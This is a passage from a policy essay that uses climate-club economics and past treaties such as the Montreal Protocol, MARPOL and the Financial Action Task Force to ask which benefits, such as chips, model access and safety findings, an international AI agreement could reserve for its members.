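The American figures help explain this. If costs rise with the square of the carbon price, as in the simple model, doubling both the target and the damage per ton quadruples the net cost of joining. The American cost of $8.2 billion becomes about $33 billion at a carbon price of $50 and $131 billion at $100. Avoiding the 4 per cent tariff is still worth about $52 billion if the same regions belong, so the United States would join at $50 but not at $100. Each region that stays out also weakens the penalty for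 the others, because one fewer region imposes the tariff.

Six of the 44 combinations produced no stable coalition. With a $50 target and a 2 per cent tariff, for instance, membership cycled among small groups averaging 2.9 regions. Across the 40 combinations with a positive tariff, Canada joined in 88 per cent of cases, China in 63 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent.

Regions were worse off with the club than without it in 12 per cent of cases. South Africa and Eurasia, which have carbon-intensive economies, lost most often. Most regions gain more from lower emissions than they lose by joining or paying the tariff, so the club does not entrap them.

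### Later versions of the climate club

The 2015 model treats technology as fixed. *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus 2021) extends it to many periods. An earlier version, *Climate Club Futures*, finds that penalties and rapid technological change can together achieve deep emissions cuts, but neither can do so alone. This fits the American example. Cheaper clean technology reduces the cost of joining without weakening the tariff, but without a tariff, each country still prefers to leave the work to others. Cheaper methods of testing AI could similarly help a testing agreement.

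*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) uses a more detailed model of trade, with many industries and global supply chains. In that model, carbon border taxes achieve only 3.4 per cent of what globally optimal carbon pricing would, while a climate club achieves between 33 and 68 per cent. The European Union has adopted the weaker policy, a carbon border charge, but according to *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma*, EU institutions hope it will prompt other countries to adopt equally strict climate policies.

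Iverson objects that Nordhaus fixes the target price before anyone joins. A small club would choose a lower target, since it counts only the damage to its own members, and it would be more exposed to retaliation. He also points out that Nordhaus's algorithm may find only one stable coalition when there are several.

Iverson proposes a club with two tiers. A few large economies, the first tier, set their own carbon price, and everyone else must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. The first tier has a stronger incentive to act because other countries match part of whatever it does. If the United States and the European Union formed an ordinary club that nobody else joined, global emissions cuts would rise from 7 to 9 per cent of the efficient level. If they instead formed the first tier of a two-tier club, they would price carbon at 60 per cent of the global damage and require others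 to charge 43 per cent of that price. Cuts would then reach 32 per cent of the efficient level.

These figures include a correction to an error in Iverson's earlier calibration. They also rely on his assumption that the amount the first tier can demand without starting a trade war rises in proportion to its share of world output. He concedes that this formula is ad hoc. The tiered approach could still suit AI, since states with frontier developers might accept inspections themselves and ask other countries only for incident reports.

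Members could also pay others to join. Nordhaus excludes such payments because a club that could divide its gains freely might have an empty core, meaning that under any division some group of countries would do better on its own. Dutta and Mateen (2025) are more optimistic in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*. In their model, a club has at most three members without payments, but it can include half of all countries if members pay non-members. If non-members can make payments too, there is an equilibrium in which every country joins.

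*Side payments* simulates countries of different sizes and finds that one or two large emitters could start a club that grows to cover a substantial share of global emissions. This requires the worldwide benefits of cutting emissions to be about three times the costs. But the payments could run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and legislatures may be less willing to approve them than a tariff.

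### Retaliation and the laboratory

Nordhaus assumes that countries first amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that a promise not to retaliate is not credible. Countries avoid imposing tariffs because they expect others to do the same, so a country that faces a penalty tariff does best to impose one of its own.

In theory, the effect of a trade penalty depends on whether outsiders can retaliate. If they can't, a strong enough penalty can make joining the best choice whatever other countries do. If they can, linking trade to a public good produces at best an assurance game, in which joining is worthwhile only after more than half of the other countries have joined. If free riding is worth more than free trade with everyone, the link achieves nothing.

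They also argue that Nordhaus's algorithm hides the coordination problem. When the ten-developer scheme has no members, it is stable if developers move one at a time, but it fails Nordhaus's stricter test because all ten would gain by joining together. The test assumes they would manage to do so.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people manage it in an experiment with 600 students at two German universities. The students played in anonymous groups of five for 25 rounds and earned real money. Each round, they handed in either a red card to contribute to the public good or a black card to keep the money. The instructions never mentioned trade or public goods.

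For the first five rounds, every student received the gains from free trade automatically. The groups then voted before each later set of five rounds on whether to link the two issues. In a linked game, students who contributed traded freely with one another, but contributors and non-contributors imposed tariffs on each other. Free trade with all four others was worth 12 in the high-stakes version and 4 in the low-stakes version. Contributing was more profitable than not contributing if at least three others contributed in the high-stakes version, but only if all four did in the low-stakes version.

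Linking the games could leave everyone worse off if only some players contributed. When two of the five players contributed in a linked high-stakes game, the contributors got 7 each and the others got 15 each. Without a link, the same choices gave the contributors 16 each and the others 21 each.

Under the unilateral rule, one vote linked the issues for everyone. Under the multilateral rule, a link needed three votes when the stakes were high and four when they were low, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. The table shows the final five rounds, with 20 groups for each combination of stakes and rule.

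| Stakes and rule | Groups that linked | Contribution rate in linked groups | Payoff if linked | Payoff if not linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, unilateral | 80% | 94% | 21.7 | 17.9 |
| High, multilateral | 95% | 99% | 21.6 | 18.8 |
| Low, unilateral | 75% | 72% | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| Low, multilateral | 75% | 100% | 14.0 | 10.2 |

Early attempts to link the issues could go much worse than the averages suggest. In the low-stakes game, all 20 groups under the unilateral rule linked the issues at the first vote, but they then earned an average of 10.8 per round, less than the 11.3 they had earned without a link. Only 40 per cent of groups under the multilateral rule linked at the first vote, but all of those groups contributed fully and earned 14. After a failure, groups under the unilateral rule either kept failing or gave up on the link in 15 of 18 cases.

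Two other versions of the experiment used a majority vote but did not require those who voted for the link to contribute. They did no better than the unilateral rule, so the binding commitment seems to have mattered more than the vote. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the treaties on the ozone layer and on oil pollution at sea used a similar design.

The experiment is good evidence that people struggle to coordinate when success requires nearly everyone to take part. It is weaker evidence about governments, which differ in size and can negotiate. The experiment also guaranteed free trade whenever the issues were unlinked, so it could not show whether a failed link would cause a lasting trade war.

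### Reserving part of the benefit

Members can also make joining more attractive by keeping some of the benefit they produce for themselves. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2019) models a population in which each actor can stay out, join and contribute, or join without contributing. A fraction e of the benefit goes only to members, and the rest goes to everyone, including members.

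Suppose 20 members produce a benefit of 100 and reserve half of it for themselves, so each gets 2.5 from the reserved half. If membership costs 1, joining is worthwhile. The other half doesn't affect the decision because outsiders get it too. If members reserved only a tenth, each would get 0.5 from it, and nobody would want to join. The break-even share is one fifth, which gives each member 1.

A large reserved share attracts members, but they may still not contribute. In the main version of the model, actors do not understand the game and tend to copy whoever is doing better. In a single coalition, contributors and non-contributors receive the same benefit, so contributors are always worse off by the cost of contributing. Others copy the non-contributors until there is nothing left to share, and then the members leave. This happens however large e is.

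Several overlapping coalitions encourage contribution better than a single one does. A contributor's coalitions each include at least that one contributor, so on average they produce more than a non-contributor's. Actors who compare results can see that contributing benefits them. In simulations with half of the benefit reserved for members, smaller and more numerous coalitions led to more members and more contributions.

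The result assumes that each actor behaves the same way in every coalition and that all coalitions face the same problem. A country might instead share incident reports in one group and withhold them in another. The copying rule also understates governments' ability to work out the consequences of a treaty. Vasconcelos and colleagues find that actors who understand the game can sustain a single coalition if an additional contribution raises the benefit enough.

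*Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, which presents a related model of climate cooperation, suggests using rewards while few cooperate, when they work best, and switching to punishment once cooperation has reached a certain level. This is consistent with Nordhaus's results, in which a small club has too little trade to punish non-members effectively.

### When a penalty is credible

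A threat to penalize non-members is credible if members would still want to carry it out after it had failed to persuade. That depends largely on how the penalty would affect the members themselves.

Suppose each member of the ten-developer scheme imposes a loss of 0.5 on every outsider. This cancels the spillover, so outsiders always get 0. Penalizing an outsider may raise a member's own payoff by 0.5, leave it unchanged, or lower it by 0.5.

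| Penalty | Payoff to a lone member | Joining pays once |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 9 others are in |
| Earns each member 0.5 per outsider | 0.5 | nobody else is needed |
| Costs members nothing | −4 | 5 others are in |
| Costs each member 0.5 per outsider | −8.5 | 6 others are in |

A profitable penalty removes the need for a critical mass, since even the first developer gains by joining. Retaliation reduces that profit, as a cost would. If each outsider responds by imposing a loss of 0.5 on every member, a penalty that would have earned 0.5 earns nothing, and joining is once again worthwhile only if five others join.

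Small tariffs can be profitable for the country imposing them because they push down the prices that foreign exporters receive. By contrast, when a government stops its companies from selling chips or model access to an outsider, those companies lose revenue, so this penalty belongs in the last row of the table. Nordhaus contrasts his tariffs with the sanctions that other researchers have studied, which usually hurt the countries imposing them as well.

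Excluding non-members harms members less with some resources than with others. Members benefit from keeping outsiders out of a crowded pool of chips. Refusing to share test results with outsiders does members almost no harm at first, but they lose whatever the outsiders would have reported in return.

A state may profit from cutting off a rival's access to chips because this slows the rival's AI programme. That makes the threat to cut off non-members easy to believe, but it also makes it hard to believe that access will be restored once the rival joins. A government that expects its competitors to find new reasons to withhold chips has little incentive to join and accept their inspectors.

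An outsider is at least as likely to retaliate against a ban as against tariffs. It could withhold raw materials, close its market or stop sharing its own safety findings. It could also develop substitutes, which would permanently weaken the penalty. A ban needs every major supplier to take part, as in Belfield's proposal for chip exports, whereas tariffs do some damage even if one country doesn't impose them.

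Nordhaus thought it unwise to fit his uniform tariff into existing trade law and wanted that law explicitly amended. But *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club that would work within World Trade Organization rules. It would use high tariffs and export taxes on carbon-intensive trade with non-members, as well as a uniform tariff surcharge.

Members of an AI agreement could normally keep a jointly owned database or pool of chips to themselves without changing trade law. But a ban on private sales of chips is a trade restriction, and governments would probably have to defend it on national security grounds. That defence would be less convincing if they offered to lift the ban in exchange for an unrelated concession.

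Loss of access could be a larger penalty than a tariff. Nordhaus's tariffs failed to support the $100 target because the penalty was too small compared with the cost of joining. An outsider that depends on foreign chips or models might accept much stricter rules to keep them. But the more an outsider buys, the more revenue its suppliers lose by cutting it off. Members could avoid some of this loss by threatening to withhold new shared resources that they would have to ration anyway, instead of existing sales.

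## What earlier international agreements show

Governments have had to decide whether to join real agreements on chemicals, ships, banking and nuclear technology. Simulations and laboratory games can vary one rule at a time, but nobody can rerun the Montreal Protocol without its trade ban. A past case therefore supports the idea that exclusion motivates governments to join only if the other explanations for what happened are weaker.

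### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, and no country can keep another from benefiting. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers used these cheap, non-toxic chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, and to clean electronics. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1998, and later agreed to stop almost completely by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used small amounts of CFCs per person got ten extra years.

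Countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol stood to lose trade. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that members had to stop buying CFCs from outsiders and, later, stop selling to them. Members also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to consider banning products made with CFCs but containing none, which would have covered a lot of electronics. Outsiders could avoid these restrictions without joining if they proved they were keeping to the Protocol's limits.

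| Year | Trade rules and money | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Members stop importing CFCs from outsiders and agree to create a fund for poorer countries | Before the fund, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela are the only major CFC users in the developing world that belong |
| 1991 | The fund begins work | China joins |
| 1992 | | South Korea and India join |
| 1993 | Members stop exporting CFCs to outsiders and importing products that contain them, but drop the idea of banning goods made with CFCs | |
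| 1997 | | 163 countries belong |
| 2009 | | Every country belongs |

The timing suggests that the trade ban was not the only reason developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol. The ban had been in the text since 1987, yet few of them joined until funding was available. China, India and South Korea joined before the harshest restrictions began in 1993, so those restrictions could have influenced them only as a threat.

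*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains why the threat was too weak for China and India. Both could make their own CFCs and could have supplied other countries outside the agreement, creating a separate trading bloc that would have undermined the ban. They made clear that they would join only if rich countries helped to pay. The rich countries set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover China and India.

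The fund and the ban could work together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving up CFCs costs a country 10, and that being cut off from trade with members costs 12 for a country that imports its CFCs and 3 for a self-sufficient one. The ban alone should bring in the importer, but the self-sufficient country also needs a payment of more than 7. If it stays out and sells CFCs to the importer, the importer's loss from the ban might drop to 4, and then the importer stays out too. Paying the self-sufficient country to join therefore brings in both.

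The OECD similarly credits the fund with achieving critical mass by bringing in China and India, after which the trade restrictions made joining the best choice for nearly every other country. In terms of tipping sets, the fund paid to bring in the last members of the set. The OECD also concedes that nobody can separate the contributions of the different incentives.

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade ban persuaded countries to join. Its CFC production rose from 36 to 52 per cent of its consumption between 1989 and 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put its cost of switching far above anything it could expect from the fund. However, it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and its main customers were in the United States and Europe. It had other reasons to join, including access to new technology and the ten-year delay, but the threat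 to its exports better explains why a country with a growing CFC industry would give it up.

The Protocol's members never carried out the threat to Korean electronics. In 1993 their technical experts advised that finding traces of CFCs in finished goods would be very expensive and sometimes impossible, and the members dropped the idea. Korea had already joined in 1992. A threat can evidently work before anyone knows whether members can carry it out, but a government would be unwise to rely on that happening again.

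Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate whether countries followed one another into the Protocol. He found that they did, which fits the trade explanation, but an event that affected many governments at once, such as the creation of the fund, could also have bunched the dates together.

Trade agreements that countries signed for other reasons provide a separate test. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) identifies 44 regional agreements with clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. Countries with more exposure to trade agreements ratified the Montreal Protocol's later amendments faster, particularly when the agreements had such clauses. This suggests that governments respond when trade is at stake. But most countries had already joined the treaty by then, so the finding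 provides little evidence of why they joined.

Joining also required little of developing countries at first. They could go on increasing their use of CFCs until 1999, within a per-person limit, and China's membership in 1991 did not commit it to any immediate cuts. China's consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, and India's nearly tripled. The fund even gave developing countries a reason to build more plants. DeSombre describes how China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The fund's managers eventually stopped paying for such conversions.

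### The rich countries and DuPont's substitutes

The rich producers that founded the Protocol had less to fear from a ban on trade with outsiders, so something else must explain why they joined. For the United States, the simplest explanation is that the benefits of cutting CFCs far exceeded the cost, which left it no incentive to free ride. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites official estimates that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancers, even if no other country acted.

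DeSombre recounts that American companies expected strict regulation at home whatever happened abroad, and preferred a treaty that would impose similar costs on their foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest American producer, joined the call for international rules during the negotiations. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* argues that some American companies also saw the treaty as a way to sell the next generation of chemicals, which they were already patenting.

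Substitutes for CFCs do not seem to have been ready before the negotiations, though the story is often told that way. DuPont found other propellants for spray cans in the 1970s, but it stopped looking for other substitutes around 1980 and started again only in 1986. The alternatives would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and without regulation nobody had a reason to buy them.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this account using patents and scientific articles. She compared 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs with other industrial air pollutants unrelated to ozone. Before 1987 there were few patents on the substitutes and no upward trend. Afterwards, patents rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which compares each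 substitute with a weighted mix of chemicals chosen to match its earlier history, gives smaller increases of about 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles.

Dugoua finds a gradual rise in patents that becomes statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed the treaty. She also finds a similar increase for substitutes that consumers never encountered, so public pressure on household brands is an unlikely cause. The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the national laws that companies expected anyway. American companies faced both at once, and both affected the same chemicals. A steep American tax on CFCs, which began in 1990, then made expensive substitutes competitive.

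Dugoua's results weaken the claim that the treaty merely ratified what industry had already achieved, but they are compatible with the claim that DuPont expected to develop substitutes before its competitors once the search began. Both the results and DuPont's expectation would help explain why governments that agreed to a 50 per cent cut in 1987 could agree to a total phase-out five years later, because the first cut created a market for research that made the next cut cheaper.

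The trade ban therefore probably led some countries to join the Protocol, but only after others had joined for different reasons. It was a strong incentive for countries that needed to buy chemicals from members or sell goods to them. It did not persuade China and India, and the United States would have had good reason to act without it.

### Unleaded petrol

Unleaded petrol spread across the world without penalties on countries that kept leaded petrol. Lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust, and American carmakers needed converters to meet pollution limits for their 1975 models. The United States therefore required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974. Heal and Kunreuther point out that this early start made the switch cheaper for the countries that followed.

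Countries lost little by waiting, and many waited a long time. The European Union banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars in 2000, when most poor countries still used it. A United Nations campaign that began in 2002 helped the rest switch. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021, which was 47 years after the American rule.

The health evidence is an important rival explanation for the switch to unleaded petrol. Lead from exhaust harms the brains of children living near the road, so a country that bans leaded petrol gets most of the benefit itself. Governments had a reason to switch whatever their neighbours did, and falling costs mainly affected when they switched. The case is encouraging for a safety measure that protects the country adopting it, such as a test that catches faults in its own AI systems. It is much less informative about a measure that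 mostly benefits other countries.

### Oil-tanker construction

Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability, then pump the oily water into the sea before loading again. Governments agreed in 1954 to limit these discharges, but captains could break the rule far from land with little chance of anyone noticing. The MARPOL convention, agreed in 1973 and revised in 1978, required large new tankers to have separate tanks for seawater, which an inspector could see in port.

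Mitchell (1994), in *Regime Design Matters*, compared discharge limits with equipment requirements for tankers. Violations of the limits were common, but 98 per cent of the tankers built after 1982 had both separate ballast tanks and equipment for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil. Washing saves oil and can pay for itself, but separate tanks add to the cost of a ship and leave less room for cargo, so owners had no commercial reason to install them without the rule.

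The standard spread because a tanker visits many ports but has only one design. Suppose separate tanks cost an owner 5, and access to each of ten ports is worth 2. If two ports turn away ships without the tanks, the owner would lose 4, which is less than the tanks cost, so it builds the old design. If a third port does the same, the owner would lose 6, so it builds the new one. The other seven ports can then adopt the rule without losing traffic. Ports that don't adopt it also get cleaner ships, but this free riding does no harm because the ships have the tanks either way.

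American pressure was also important. After a series of accidents in the winter of 1976 to 1977, the United States threatened to impose its own construction rules if other governments did not agree on stricter ones. This is more an example of the port explanation than a rival to it, since a threat from one enormous oil importer had more force than one from several small ones. The case is therefore not very encouraging for a group of countries whose combined market a shipowner could do without.

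Private companies also did much of the enforcement. Insurers and the societies that certify ships checked the equipment before a tanker went into service. Without being party to any treaty, they could refuse a ship that would have trouble entering port.

### The Financial Action Task Force

Banks play a similar part in the rules against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 group of rich countries set up in 1989, writes standards, assesses countries against them, shares the assessments among its members and publishes the names of countries with serious weaknesses. Many foreign banks reduce their dealings with countries on its grey list because extra checks cost money and a mistake could bring a fine, although the listing does not require them to stop.

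In 2000 and 2001 the task force named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative. By 2006 all of them had changed their laws or practices enough to get off that list. The task force lists countries for weak rules whether or not they are members. South Africa and Turkey were both members when it put them on the grey list in the 2020s.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) provides the most direct evidence of how banks react when the task force lists a country. It uses ten years of records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment instructions, covering more than 200 countries and territories. After a country was listed, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 10 per cent, while the number it sent did not change.

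The best-known estimate of the wider economic damage is much larger. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. They used an algorithm to choose which of many economic and political differences to control for. The estimate seems high, and grey-listing may not explain all of it, since a corruption scandal could both lead to a listing and frighten investors away. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), in *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows*, found no general effect of blacklisting on bank flows, so the size of the penalty remains uncertain.

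These penalties are credible because no government has to make a sacrifice to impose them. Each bank cuts back its business with the listed country to protect itself, and would do so even if that country's allies objected. The penalties are weaker against a country with few foreign banking links, which has little to lose. North Korea, for example, has been on the harshest list since 2011.

### Where conditional benefits failed

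The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Nearly every country joined. India, Pakistan and Israel did not, and all three built nuclear weapons.

India received a research reactor from Canada before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and it used plutonium from this reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Supplier countries then tightened their rules and cut India off from most nuclear trade. India's civilian programme fell far behind its targets, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. In 2008 the suppliers gave it an exemption, with strong support from the United States, which wanted closer relations. The exemption gave India access to nuclear trade, the main benefit reserved for treaty members, even though it had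 not joined.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union made this a condition of supplying power reactors. The Soviet Union never delivered the reactors. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A benefit that members promise but don't provide gives a country no reason to stay, but the reactors probably would not have been enough to keep North Korea in the treaty. A government that values nuclear weapons more than civilian nuclear help will turn down the help, or take it and keep the weapons programme.

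Civilian nuclear assistance can also encourage proliferation. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries that received it were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Countries that already wanted weapons may have sought out the assistance, so the link may not be entirely causal. India's reactor still shows that civilian assistance can contribute to a weapons programme.

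The treaty's wide membership is poor evidence that civilian help attracted its members. Most countries had no prospect of building a nuclear weapon, and many that could have built one relied on an ally's protection. These countries gave up little by joining, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either.

In climate diplomacy, conditional promises have failed when no penalty backed them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recounts that in 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, it offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent on the same terms, but the others refused again and it settled for 8 per cent.

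The United States then stayed out of Kyoto. Its absence strengthened the bargaining position of Canada and Japan, which obtained generous credit for their forests as a condition of ratifying. Russia joined with more emission permits than it needed. Kyoto therefore kept many of its members by requiring less of them, and Canada still missed its target by a wide margin. An offer to act if others do will bring in only countries that want the joint result enough to contribute to it, not those that would rather leave the work to others.

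### From these cases to a general rule

Exclusion seems to have worked where outsiders needed something that members or private companies controlled and could not easily get elsewhere. South Korea needed customers, tanker owners needed ports, and listed countries needed foreign banks. By contrast, China could make its own CFCs, and India could run a weapons programme without imported reactors.

The successes also began with actors that had a reason to move before others did. American estimates showed that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, and lead-free petrol protected the country that adopted it. The ozone and tanker agreements relied on what officials could count or see. When members of the Montreal Protocol could not detect CFCs in electronics, they gave up on banning those goods. Where the threat of exclusion had little effect, as with China, money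 did more to bring countries in. None of these features is present in every success, and lead-free petrol spread without any exclusion.

People often conclude from the Montreal Protocol that agreements should start small. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that only 46 countries ratified it at first, but that they included the main producers. *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements* (Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab, 2023) gives some broader support for this. It also stresses early ratification by key players, and it finds that regional agreements achieve higher participation than global ones.

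DeSombre is more cautious about treating the Montreal Protocol as a model. The chemicals it controlled were few, man-made and used for a limited range of purposes, and the companies that made them were well placed to make the replacements. Advanced AI is a general-purpose technology, and a developer that gives up a dangerous system may have no equally profitable substitute to sell.

A larger problem is that people remember these agreements because they are famous. Suppose that 40 out of 100 agreements exclude outsiders from something valuable and 60 do not, and that one in ten of each kind attracts nearly every country. Exclusion would make no difference to participation. But a writer looking for successful agreements that exclude outsiders would find four, and might never examine the 36 that failed despite exclusion or the six that succeeded without it. The cases are also not independent.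 The United States and Europe had the largest markets in most of them, so the size of those markets may explain part of the apparent effect of exclusion.

A few selected cases can show that exclusion sometimes changes what governments do, and the nuclear case shows one thing that can make it fail, but they are not enough to estimate how often exclusion works. To judge whether a penalty would change a particular state's behavior, it would be more useful to find out what that state buys from the members, how soon it could make the same things itself, and how much it wants what the agreement would take away.

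## What an AI agreement could reserve for its members

Existing international AI bodies make most of what they produce available to everyone. In 2024 several governments set up a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 the network published its first guide to good practice in testing AI systems, which anyone can download. Members help write the guidance and meet one another's experts, but a country that only wants to test models loses little by staying out.

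Other shared tools are just as open. Several national institutes and independent testers already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits nine governments and nine companies to publishing their non-sensitive test results in a public repository. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, though Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did. On incidents, the signatories agreed only that better reporting would be valuable and that they would explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

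The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Any company could use the scale. But only members receive the reports on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that they agreed in 2025 to share with one another.

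Free access is good for safety, but it leaves little reason to join an agreement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) named participation as a main difficulty for any body that sets AI standards, and tentatively suggested joint development or access to advanced AI as the incentive. Later proposals rely on five resources, some of which would work much better than others.

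| Resource | Can members exclude outsiders? | Does a new member add value? | Main substitutes | Does sharing spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, while key suppliers agree | Only if it supplies chips | Home-made chips, smuggling, more efficient methods | Yes, unless members can check how others use them |
| Frontier models | Yes, for some months | Little | Free models, copying | Yes |
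| Safety and security knowledge | Only while it stays secret | Yes, until leaks outweigh the gain | Independent discovery | Test methods rarely do, details of weaknesses do |
| Certificates | Yes, by law | Yes, if it has a useful market | The home market and other outsiders | No |
| Joint laboratory | Yes, by licence | Yes, by sharing costs | Buying or downloading models | It creates another frontier developer |

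### Advanced chips

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement includes a chip ban for uncertified states. He notes that the companies at the crucial steps of chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He also notes that only about one in 400,000 chips is a most-advanced AI chip, so a ban would barely affect ordinary electronics.

A stockpile of these chips soon becomes outdated, because better ones replace them. Suppose a given sum buys twice as much computing power every two years. A country that spent that sum just before a ban would have half as much computing power as a member that spent the same two years later, and a quarter as much as one that waited four years. The outsider falls further behind even if nobody else joins and members add no new penalties.

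Ownership of chips is very concentrated. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent in October 2025, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. The gap was still wide a year later. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

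For exclusion, though, control of supply matters more than ownership. Europe could buy more chips if its suppliers agreed, while China has to make its own or evade the controls. In 2024 Belfield judged that smuggling was small and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. This makes foreign chips less valuable as a reward, though it does not prove that China can do without them, because running a finished model is easier than training a new one.

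Belfield also concedes that a ban encourages outsiders to find methods that need less computing power. This could undermine his proposals more than smuggling would, because they assume that progress in AI will keep requiring more computing power.

Sharing chips is dangerous if members cannot see how others use them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would address this by requiring that all large groups of chips be monitored. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and required approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

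Members of this coalition would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Reluctant states could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. The ban is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek's R1 model, released in 2025, which took about four times the permitted computing power.

Belfield's certified states could buy chips and compete to build the most advanced AI, while members of the coalition could only run existing systems and train smaller ones. The coalition's reward is safer to give but less valuable to a state that hopes to catch up, so the draft depends more on governments fearing superintelligence.

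### Access to frontier models

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that leading AI states could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and some of the money that AI earns. Those states could make any of the three conditional on following safety rules.

A developer can easily refuse access to a new model, as Britain found in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. Officials said they wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times'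 *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and add that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models.

Britain was a member of the testing network throughout, but membership did not protect its access to models. An agreement could make such discretionary access a right, for example by promising every member's institute access to models two weeks before release. The promise would be most useful to countries with good testers and no frontier developers. Members would still depend on the United States to honour it when it had a security reason to delay access.

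Ordinary access is a much weaker incentive because most countries already have it. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT was unavailable in only seven United Nations member states and parts of Ukraine. They warn that sharing the benefits of AI may be redundant where markets spread them anyway. An agreement could instead reserve early access for its members, or access to models so good at hacking that developers restrict them. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the American government had begun to decide which organisations could use such models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

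Outsiders can also wait for a free substitute. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so anyone with enough computing power can run it and nobody can withdraw it. The AI Security Institute tested two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months, so its midpoint has fallen by nearly a third, from 8 months to 5.5.

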